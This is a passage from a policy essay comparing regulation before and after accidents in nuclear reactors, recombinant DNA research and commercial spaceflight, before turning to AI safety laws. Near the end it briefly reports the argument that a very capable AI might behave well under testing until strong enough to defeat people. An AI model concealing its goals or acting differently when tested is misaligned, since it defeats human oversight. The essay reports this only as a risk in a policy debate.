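A 1958 application for a reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, showed why the regulators also wanted fixed limits. The company estimated that after such an accident, someone who stayed at the edge of the site for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The regulators thought this was much too high to accept as a standard, but they approved the site on conditions, hoping that design changes and research would show the real dose to be lower.

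Beck's staff then drafted numerical criteria. A person at the boundary of the exclusion area should receive no more than 25 rems to the whole body, or 300 to the thyroid, in the first two hours of an accident. People had to be able to leave a larger surrounding area in time. The nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the edge of that larger area, in case an accident was worse than "credible".

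The advisory committee objected to making these numbers binding, having seen the weakness in the method before any accident revealed it. Its chairman in 1960, Leslie Silverman, wrote that nobody could prove the numbers by experiment and that they might give the public a false impression of certainty. The committee also feared that applicants who had met the numbers would be less alert to dangers no one had foreseen. Beck replied that applicants would work harder, if only to show that their reactors did better than the standard calculation. The two sides agreed to call the criteria a guide, and the AEC adopted them in 1962.

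### Was it really anticipation?

The atomic bombings of August 1945 made people afraid of atomic energy, and fear of losing control of the bombs led Congress to keep the technology in government hands in 1946. Without that monopoly, the AEC could not have withheld fuel from North Carolina State. But the reactor rules addressed the slow escape of fission products from a machine that cannot explode like a bomb. Hiroshima was a different kind of disaster if the hazard is defined as the rules define it.

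Two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory died after accidents in August 1945 and May 1946, when plutonium they were handling by hand briefly started a chain reaction. These accidents came before Teller's committee and were closer to the reactor hazard, but they threatened nobody outside the building, so they were not major-hazard disasters.

In December 1952 a research reactor at Chalk River in Canada ran out of control, damaging its fuel and flooding the basement with radioactive water. Nobody died. McCullough, Mills and Teller listed a paper on the clean-up among their references, so American experts were learning from it. But the hazards summary report was already required by 1951, and Chalk River was a near miss. The first deaths in an American reactor accident came in January 1961, when an accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators.

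Some parts of the regime did come from earlier harm. Doctors, technicians and others had suffered burns, sterility and cancer from X-rays and radium before an American committee recommended the first numerical dose limit in 1934, and the AEC's radiation rules of 1957 followed later versions of that committee's advice. Pressure vessel rules similarly began with boiler explosions in the nineteenth century, which led many American cities and states to pass laws. Engineers replaced these laws with a standard code in 1915 and adapted it for reactors by 1963. The AEC could write rules for an accident that had not happened partly because other technologies had already injured people in related ways.

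On balance, the American regime is anticipatory. The first official warning came in 1947, and the regime had a workable design by 1951. Private operators had binding duties by 1956, before any reactor anywhere had caused a disaster.

Britain passed its law to license nuclear installations in 1959, later than the United States. In October 1957, a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for bombs had caught fire. Radioactive iodine spread over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities poured away milk for weeks. Windscale is arguably a disaster by the standard that makes Seveso one, which would make Britain's regime reactive. But the fire and the law are less closely connected than the dates suggest. Britain was already building its first commercial nuclear stations, which would have needed some kind of licensing, and the Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran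 Windscale.

### Three Mile Island

The maximum credible accident was a sudden, violent break in a large pipe. By the late 1960s, designers were relying on emergency pumps to refill the reactor after such a break, because melted fuel in a very large reactor might burn through the containment. The pumps started automatically, since no operator could react fast enough.

On 28 March 1979 a much smaller failure began at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The instruments led the operators to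 think that there was too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The heat of the fission products then melted much of the fuel.

The physics behind the Three Mile Island accident was known by 1955, when McCullough and colleagues explained how a shut-down reactor could melt if it lost its cooling and recommended standby cooling systems. The plant had such a system, but nobody had prepared its operators for an accident in which they might turn it down by mistake.

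President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse. It did not put all the blame on the operators, because their training was poor, their procedures were confusing, and the control room was badly designed for an emergency. Regulators and companies had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which machines had to handle, and gave much less attention to small ones, which develop slowly and whose outcome depends on what people do. Silverman's committee had expected a standard accident to make companies less watchful, and something close to that had happened across the industry.

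The commission also found that the operators had not received a warning from an earlier near miss, the kind of event that incident reporting is meant to catch. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania.

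Planning for a worst accident still protected the public at Three Mile Island. The AEC's reviewers had insisted on a containment building in case a large pipe broke, and the building held in almost all of the radioactive material. The commission expected the radiation to have a negligible effect on people's health and thought the main harm to them was mental stress. By those results, the accident was a near miss for the plant's neighbours, though it destroyed the reactor.

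By 1979 the AEC no longer existed. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes its duty both to encourage nuclear power and to make it safe as a "statutory conflict of interest". The AEC never promised absolute safety, and Walker's shorter history credits its staff with using the best science available. But the AEC treated the industry's growth as more urgent than safety, which gradually damaged its credibility. According to Mazuzan and Walker, it had already lost some trust in the 1950s by always interpreting evidence about fallout from bomb tests in the most reassuring way. Both historians worked for the agency that inherited the AEC's safety staff, which makes their criticism more persuasive.

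Congress abolished the AEC and in 1975 gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry. Kemeny's commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude persisted at the NRC. It also thought that after years without harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe had become a conviction, and that the volume of regulations had led people to equate compliance with safety.

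Emergency planning had suffered most from this confidence. Battelle had written a catastrophe plan for a research reactor in the 1950s, but in 1979 the communities around Three Mile Island had no detailed plans for a serious accident, and officials argued for days about whether to evacuate. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that regulators had given such plans a low priority, partly because they trusted the reactors' design and partly because they did not want to alarm the public. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made adequate off-site emergency plans a condition for operating a nuclear power station.

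## Recombinant DNA: containment rules for a hazard that had harmed no one

By the early 1970s biologists had learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into a living cell that would copy it. They began to worry that this could be dangerous, but nobody knew how to calculate the danger. The designers of early reactors, by contrast, could at least calculate how much radioactivity an accident might release.

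A typical experiment began with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome. Researchers cut the loop with enzymes, joined a fragment of foreign DNA to the cut ends, and put the loop back into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli* (E. coli). The altered bacteria might one day make useful substances such as insulin. But some strains of E. coli live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If an altered bacterium escaped, it might spread or pass its new gene to a disease-causing one.

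### A pause that scientists asked for

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first meeting on the risks, held in 1973, to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. That June, scientists at another conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter. The Academy appointed a committee chaired by Berg, and *Science* published the committee's letter on 26 July 1974.

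In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. Its members included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to develop the technique and stood to lose from a delay.

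Some scientists objected that the letter interfered with their freedom to do research. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". In Britain, the Medical Research Council instructed its staff to comply.

About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most experiments could go ahead behind suitable barriers. These should match the estimated risk, be stricter at first and change as knowledge improved. Participants were encouraged that they could breed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory. They still wanted to defer experiments with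 the most dangerous organisms and with toxin genes.

### How the guidelines worked

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had already created an advisory committee, which first met the day after Asilomar closed. On 23 June 1976 NIH announced guidelines that applied at once to its own laboratories, grant holders and contractors. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (1976), they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

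Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, describes them in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 and P3 added safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building, and P4 required an isolated, purpose-built facility.

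Biological containment for E. coli had three levels. EK1 used K-12, a common laboratory strain, with plasmids or viruses that were unlikely to spread. For EK2, researchers weakened the bacterium or the DNA that carried the foreign gene, and laboratory tests had to show that the gene would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

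Each experiment needed a combination of the two. The table shows the levels for experiments that inserted a mixture of DNA fragments from an organism not known to cause disease or make toxins.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that naturally exchange genes with E. coli | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
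| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Primate DNA came under the strictest rules because its genes might work in the human body or it might carry hidden viruses that infect people. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed, so a researcher who wanted to use primate DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories. A researcher who purified a single harmless fragment could move down one level of either physical (P) or biological (EK) containment.

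The guidelines barred some experiments, such as those using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or genes for very powerful toxins. They also barred anyone from deliberately releasing an altered organism into the environment, even for a useful purpose.

The lead researcher had to estimate the hazard, plan for accidents, train staff, and report any accident or serious illness. The grant application had to include the estimate and the proposed containment. A biohazard committee at each institution certified the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the researcher's judgment. The guidelines had most of the elements of a major-hazard regime, including a duty holder, a written safety case and outside review, but NIH could apply them only to people who sought its funding.

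### Congress does not act

Several other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, and most companies chose to follow them. For a time, a law covering everyone seemed likely. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that some federal legislation would eventually control the research.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes one proposal to stop all the research until someone had assessed the risk and others to license researchers and laboratories. Four committees held hearings in 1977. The main Senate and House bills both got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. Congress also did not act on a narrower bill in 1980, which would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government.

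According to Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, many researchers at first urged Congress to set uniform national rules. Some states and cities were starting to make their own, and researchers feared a patchwork. But the Senate bill would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists. In June 1977, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates at the Gordon Conference, the meeting series that had first raised the alarm, signed a letter opposing the bill. The bill's supporters also disagreed over whether a federal law should prevent states and cities from setting stricter rules.

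With no accident to keep the public worried, the bills depended on support from scientists, who by then were less afraid of the research itself.

### What changed the experts' minds

Some reassuring evidence existed when NIH wrote its guidelines. Singer reports that K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy gut, though it can survive passing through. In tests designed to resemble natural conditions, the approved plasmids moved to other bacteria so rarely that researchers usually could not detect the transfer. In at least one case, someone swallowed about 100 billion particles of lambda, a bacterial virus that researchers used to carry foreign DNA, and none were found in the faeces.

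These results dealt with whether a bacterium or its DNA would spread, not with whether a foreign gene could make a harmless bacterium dangerous. Researchers could test that only by putting foreign genes into bacteria. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk", as *Trust in Science* quotes him. Containment let researchers run these experiments behind barriers and see what happened.

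In April 1977, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the NIH advisory committee, sent the agency's director a letter with evidence for looser rules. By 1978, Johnson writes, experience had shown the guidelines to be unnecessarily restrictive. The first relaxation came in December 1978. NIH did not publish its proposed plan for a formal risk-assessment programme until April 1979, so that programme cannot explain it. Later relaxations could also draw on several years of laboratory work. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of NIH's oversight, reports that this work had "proven to be generally safe" by 1982 and describes the fading fear of an accidental release.

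The December 1978 guidelines included a procedure for changing them. NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of them not biologists. The restrictions then fell away in stages:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment level for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used.
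- In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines.
- In April 1982 it adopted a shorter version that still required prior review of certain experiments.

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee preferred a proposal from Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision, and voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

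### Binding rules in Britain and Europe

British laboratories already had general duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act, so ministers did not need a new statute. A working party under Professor Robert Williams recommended that the law should require laboratories to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of genetic manipulation work, according to *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* (1991) by Taylor, the HSE official who served as secretary to its advisory committee on the subject. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions, as a minister told MPs (Hansard, 1976).

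At first, laboratories notified the advisory group of their experiments voluntarily. *New rules for genetic biologists*, by the news agency NZPA, reported 100 experiments from 27 centres in one year. From 1 August 1978, regulations required anyone planning such an experiment to notify both HSE and the advisory group, whoever funded it.

When an MP, Leo Abse, asked why the regulations covered only notification, the minister, John Grant, replied that the 1974 Act already protected workers and the public (Hansard, 1978). The education secretary, Shirley Williams, told MPs that HSE would ensure that laboratories had sought and followed the group's advice (Hansard, *Genetic Engineering and Manipulation*). Taylor explains that HSE's inspectors used the group's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was complying with the Act. The guidance therefore had legal weight, but the experts could revise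 it without new regulations. Like NIH, they relaxed it as evidence accumulated. New regulations in 1989 legally required risk assessments and local safety committees.

West Germany also had guidelines by 1978, but its government failed to replace them with a law. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the attempt ended in 1980 because research organisations such as the Max Planck Society resisted it.

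The European Community went further than Britain's 1978 regulations in Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990), which gave governments until October 1991 to make its rules national law. The directive covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work behind physical barriers, and divided them into a safer Group I and a Group II for the rest. Anyone using Group II organisms on an industrial scale had to send the authorities a risk assessment and information on accident prevention and emergency plans, then wait for consent. The directive also required:

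- emergency plans for the area outside the site, where necessary;
- safety information for people an accident could affect, without their having to ask;
- immediate reports of accidents, which the European Commission would collect in a register;
- government inspections.

Only the 1990 directive was fully a major-hazard regime. The NIH guidelines called for more detail than the British regulations, but companies that did not want federal money could ignore them. Britain's 1978 regulations applied to everyone, but the specific duty they imposed resembled the notification duty placed on chemical sites a few years later. The authorities could inspect laboratories under the general Act, but the regulations did not require laboratories to prove their safety in advance.

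The directive was also anticipatory, because no genetically modified micro-organism had caused a disaster anywhere. Some of its safeguards did come from experience of harm, since laboratories had developed the cabinets and working practices to handle known disease organisms. It is less certain that the hazard was still a major one, because by 1990 most experts thought that much of the work posed little danger. Regulators allowed for this by concentrating on the riskier work. In Britain today, medium-risk and high-risk work needs HSE's consent, while work with no or negligible risk does not require notification, according to HSE's *GMOs and the law*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) replaced the 1990 directive and is still in force.

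### The dispute over Asilomar's lesson

Taylor, who had helped to run the British system and so had reason to think well of it, thought the scientists had shown unusual foresight. He wrote that in most of the history of workplace safety, significant progress came "only after disaster has already taken place", whereas here laboratories had asked for a halt to their own work. He acknowledged that the early fears looked different in hindsight but said they had been "absolutely correct and proper" at the time. He also argued that the technology could not have reached the market unless scientists had first dealt with the safety questions.

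The timetable supports the claim that the mistake was easy to correct. Most experiments resumed about seven months after the letter, and the rules for the most common experiments lasted five years. NIH could change the rules after a public meeting, while changing a statute would have required another vote in Congress. The full effect on research is harder to judge, because there is little record of the experiments that scientists abandoned.

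In 1977 Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued that the response had been an over-reaction. It claimed that by April of that year Berg, Cohen, Curtiss and others who had prompted the guidelines thought they had vastly overstated the danger, and that their warning had given politicians and activists an opening to control research. But this criticism relied on knowledge that scientists did not have in July 1974. It fits the 1976 guidelines better, since NIH went beyond Asilomar even though some of the reassuring evidence about K-12 was available.

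Other critics thought too few people had taken part in the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy, who backed the Senate bill, complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. The conference concentrated on accidental harm to people, animals and plants, and did not settle who should own or profit from the technique. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living things made in a laboratory. Yi's history, published in 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, treats safety and commerce as connected from the start, because the early cloning experiments aroused both fear and excitement.

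The ban on releasing altered organisms also only postponed the dispute over releases. Field trials began in 1986, and Taylor wrote that in many respects the debate in 1990 was back where it had been in 1976. The Community adopted a second directive, covering releases, which some companies feared would be a disguised moratorium. Critics also objected that it regulated organisms according to how they were made, even though breeders might produce the same organism by traditional selection.

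Deliberate misuse received less attention than accidents. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. In their editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) paired Asilomar with the convention, which took effect a month after the meeting. They noted that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while governments negotiated the convention. The 1982 decision kept the two efforts separate, so the NIH guidelines gave university committees reviewing experiments no explicit rule against weapons work.

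## Commercial human spaceflight: a law that waits for an accident, and the case for waiting

In 1974 biologists asked for a pause in their own research until someone had worked out the risks. In 2004 the United States Congress let private spaceflight go ahead and restricted its regulator instead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, may not propose general rules for the safety of people aboard a spacecraft until 1 January 2028. Before then it can act only against a danger that has already hurt someone or nearly done so.

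Private spacecraft carry only a few people, so the risk to those on board is not a major hazard. But the law on commercial human spaceflight is the clearest example of legislators deciding in advance to wait for an accident.

### What the FAA may regulate

In 2004 SpaceShipOne, built by Scaled Composites, made the first private crewed flight into space. That December the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act gave the government authority over the safety of people on such flights, but suspended most of that authority for eight years. Supporters call the suspension a "learning period", and critics often call it a moratorium.

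Under the exception in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has "resulted in a serious or fatal injury" on a licensed or permitted commercial flight, or has contributed to an unplanned event that "posed a high risk" of one. The agency must describe the event when it issues the rule.

A near miss is therefore enough to let the FAA make a rule, but the rule must deal with whatever went wrong. Suppose a hatch seal leaks and the passengers nearly suffocate. The FAA could ban that kind of seal, but the leak would not give it the authority to demand a safety case from every company, or to ban a different seal that its engineers had calculated would fail. The law also doesn't require the FAA to do anything after an accident.

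The moratorium has never applied to the safety of people on the ground. The FAA also counts the crew as part of the system that protects the public, so it can set requirements for their training and medical fitness. Passengers rely on informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

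According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), passengers and companies must also waive claims against each other. Passengers therefore largely give up the protection of liability law, the usual alternative to regulation. That is defensible only for people who have agreed to the risk, and Congress did not require people living under the flight path to waive their claims.

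### The crash of SpaceShipTwo

Scaled built SpaceShipTwo for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell short trips to space. An aircraft carried it to high altitude and released it, then its rocket fired. For the descent, the two tail booms swung upwards to slow and steady the craft, an arrangement called the feather. Locks held the tail in place during the climb.

On 31 October 2014, during the fourth powered test flight, the copilot was supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound but did so just after 0.8. As the craft approached the speed of sound, the forces on the tail overpowered the mechanism still holding it down. The tail swung up, and the craft broke apart about 13 seconds after its release from the carrier aircraft. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

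The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explains in *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) why the crew handled the locks during the climb. Scaled's engineers had worried that a lock would jam and force the crew into a dangerous descent with the tail down. They wanted pilots to unlock early enough to discover a jam, and programmed a warning for any pilot who had not done so by 1.5 times the speed of sound. Nothing warned or stopped a pilot who unlocked too soon. Scaled's programme manager said the company had counted on the pilot "to do the right thing".

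*Deadly SpaceShipTwo Crash Caused by Co-Pilot Error* (2015), a headline from the day the NTSB announced its findings, blamed the copilot, Michael Alsbury. But the NTSB's statement of probable cause began with Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error.

To protect the public, the FAA already required anyone applying for an experimental permit to analyse the flight's hazards, including those that human error could cause. It granted Scaled a permit in 2012 and renewed it in May 2013. Then one of its engineers raised questions, and a review found that Scaled's analysis did not meet the requirement. The reviewers wanted Scaled either to request a waiver or to supply the missing information. FAA managers instead waived the requirement in July 2013, without a request from Scaled. They waived it twice more in 2014, the last time 17 days before the crash.

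The FAA gave its reasons in a Federal Register notice (2013). It said that Scaled trained its pilots thoroughly, used two chase planes to watch the craft, and flew over sparsely populated land, and that the flights would stimulate economic growth. The NTSB later found that Scaled used only one chase plane on the accident flight and had seldom run its simulator at the faster speed the notice described. The FAA was right that the public was safe, since the debris hurt nobody on the ground. But it had excused the company from analysing the kind of mistake that killed the copilot.

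FAA technical staff told investigators that managers had filtered out their questions to Scaled that did not directly concern public safety. One evaluator described "political pressure" to issue permits. The NTSB pointed out that the same feature of a vehicle can affect both the public and the people on board. Congress had limited the rules the FAA could make for occupants, and FAA managers seem to have also limited what the agency's engineers could find out.

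The FAA's space office also has a legal duty to promote the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Congress ended the FAA's similar duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a prominent air accident, but left this one in place.

### After the crash, a longer wait

The NTSB made ten recommendations, eight to the FAA and two to the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, the main trade association. They included guidance on human error, better reviews of permits and waivers, and inspectors who knew the companies they inspected. The NTSB did not recommend a new rule on occupant safety, and the FAA did not make one. The Congressional Research Service describes the crash as the only event that has met the trigger.

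This was not unreasonable. The rule on human error already existed, but the FAA had failed to enforce it. A ban on unlocking a feather too early would have affected only one design, and Virgin Galactic and Scaled took steps to prevent the same mistake without a rule. Virgin Galactic also added vibration to its simulator, which had not prepared pilots for the shaking of a real flight.

The trade association said the investigation's outcome supported extending the existing framework, according to SpaceNews. In November 2015, four months after the NTSB reported, Congress moved the end of the moratorium from April 2016 to October 2023.

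Congress has extended the moratorium eight times, twice by only about two months. It was meant to last eight years, and by January 2028 it will have lasted 23. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated on 17 November, still gives January 2028 as the end date. The FAA proposed other space rules that month, but they do not cover occupant safety. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* describes rules on when to abort a flight and on the danger from spacecraft breaking up as they return.

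The FAA cannot propose occupant rules until 2028, and final rules would come later. In 2023 it estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the first meeting of an industry committee. That committee reported in April 2025 and did not find "an urgent need for a new safety framework".

### The companies and their critics

SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all asked Congress to extend the moratorium, which was due to end on 1 January 2024, as Payload's *Space Travel Needs More Time to Take Off, Companies Argue* reported. They fly very different vehicles and don't fly often. A senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow improvements that would make flights safer. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, because a fatal accident could frighten away customers. The FAA's industry advisory committee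 thought regulation should wait until flights were routine, which "could take decades".

The safety record is good but short. By May 2025 there had been 51 commercial flights with people aboard, 36 suborbital and 15 orbital. The 2014 crash was the only one that killed or seriously injured anyone, and no passenger had died. But a spacecraft that killed its crew on one flight in ten would have about a one in five chance of completing 15 flights safely. NASA expects companies carrying its astronauts to show by calculation that the risk of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270, and 15 flights are far too few to test that.

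In a 2023 assessment ordered by Congress, the RAND Corporation recommended letting the moratorium expire. It did not find that the moratorium had itself helped the industry develop voluntary standards. The FAA thought the lack of regulation might be one reason the standards were "not as advanced as expected". The industry committee replied that the standards were developing about as fast as the industry.

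In *Private human spaceflight's future hangs on looming regulation* (Axios, 2023), Josef Koller of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, called it "very unsatisfying to just wait for an accident". George Nield, who signed the 2013 waiver as head of the FAA's space office, said in the same article that it was time to think about moving to a new regulatory framework. He warned that an accident would create pressure for quick rules and that "rushed regulations are not going to be good regulations". His warning counts against waiting, because lawmakers in a hurry may not use what the industry found out during the learning period.

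### The argument for waiting

The spaceflight debate contains a more general argument, which has four premises:

- rules written before any accident will often guess at the wrong hazards;
- early rules freeze immature designs and favour established companies, which can best afford to comply;
- accidents supply detail that theory cannot;
- it is easier to add a rule later than to remove a bad one.

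By this argument, legislators should wait until harm has shown them what to regulate. The argument also assumes that society can survive the first accident and will correct what caused it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied a careful version of this argument to AI in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain controllable. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved developers, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

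Instead they want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it. In the meantime, they support mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask who would benefit.

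### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts wrote for an international group of governments, calls the same choice the "evidence dilemma." The January 2025 edition explained that AI capabilities can advance quickly, before researchers have much evidence about the risks. If governments act on little evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may be unprepared or too late to reduce the risk. The February 2026 edition kept the idea and does not settle which mistake is worse.

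David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, which makes changing it slow and expensive. Waiting therefore produces evidence but makes it harder to act on. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse at low cost if they turn out to be wrong.

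Before deciding on stricter rules, governments can also require companies to produce evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued for this in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025). They warned that demanding strong evidence before any regulation would lead governments to neglect some risks, partly because AI companies control much of the information. Their position on incident reporting is close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, although the two groups disagree about how much danger to expect.

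### How well the premises hold up

Regulators writing early rules sometimes guess wrong, as American reactor regulators did before Three Mile Island, but the containment building they required still protected the public. Wrong guesses are also less dangerous if the law makes companies look for hazards themselves. The FAA's rule on human error covered the mistake that destroyed SpaceShipTwo, even though it did not mention the craft's feather system. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because developers have less reliable ways to find out what a model might do than engineers have for a rocket or a chemical plant.

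The worry about freezing designs applies mainly to rules that prescribe particular equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided the problem by judging each early reactor individually. That approach requires expert staff, and the FAA's space office has struggled to fill its posts. Compliance can drive out small firms, as it did one company that recovered arsenic from waste in Victoria. But in spaceflight the established companies are the ones asking Congress to wait, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the rules would protect them from competitors. An AI law can exempt small developers, but only if it can identify them without exempting a dangerous model.

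Engineers do learn from accidents, and after Flixborough they learned to check every modification to a plant. The Longford inquiry, however, mostly repeated an existing standard. SpaceShipTwo falls somewhere in between. Investigators learned a good deal about one locking system, but guidance from NASA and the Defense Department already contained the broader lesson that designers should expect skilled people to make mistakes. The NTSB also cited a 2004 study that found human factors had caused 60 per cent of mishaps with military drones.

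A learning period also doesn't guarantee that companies learn from each other. The FAA began building a database of lessons from spaceflight mishaps in 2010, and it was still incomplete when the NTSB reported in 2015. Companies were reluctant to share these lessons because competitors might use them.

The claim that rules are easier to add than to remove has the weakest support in the cases described so far. The US National Institutes of Health began loosening its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years, whereas existing British chemical sites did not have to submit safety cases until almost 15 years after Flixborough. Congress has extended the moratorium on safety rules for spacecraft passengers eight times, and the rules have still not been written. The claim is stronger for statutes, which a legislature must vote to change, than for guidelines that an agency can revise. But a legislature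 worried about bad early rules can give them an expiry date, as Congress did with the moratorium.

### Whether the first accident leaves a second chance

The argument for waiting is strongest in spaceflight because a crash over empty land kills, at most, the people on board, who have agreed to the risk. SpaceShipTwo's cameras and instruments also recorded its accident in detail, so investigators could find the cause. Edward Teller thought reactors were too dangerous for this approach, so he wanted their trials done on paper.

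People disagree about whether AI passes this test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not give a system control over anything important until it has proved reliable in less critical work, so failures should appear while the stakes are low. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a system much more capable than people might behave well until it was strong enough to defeat them. Earlier tests would then give false reassurance, and nobody would be left to learn from the accident.

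The argument for waiting can fail in less extreme cases too. If someone used a model to help make a dangerous virus, the victims would not have consented to the risk, and the virus could spread before anyone knew where it came from. A flaw in a widely used model could also cause harm in many places at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is strongest for harm that a system does during ordinary, gradual deployment. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, and for tests in which a system does damage before anyone has decided to deploy it. The AI incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on whether warnings come before a disaster.

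A survivable accident must also lead to correction. After the SpaceShipTwo accident, the companies fixed the fault, the FAA received recommendations and Congress extended the moratorium. If an AI accident had the same result, the developer might patch one system while the law stayed the same. The next spaceflight accident would probably be about as large as the last, at least while the vehicles stay small, but the next AI accident could be much larger because the systems would have become more capable.

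## AI safety laws passed without an AI catastrophe

Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that train the largest AI models to assess and reduce the risk of very serious harm. California imposed similar duties in January 2026, New York's begin in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The three states define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. When these laws passed, no AI model was known to have contributed to harm on that scale.

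Governments can pass binding laws on catastrophic AI risk before a catastrophe happens. But the laws differ widely, with one letting a regulator take a model off the market and others mainly requiring companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

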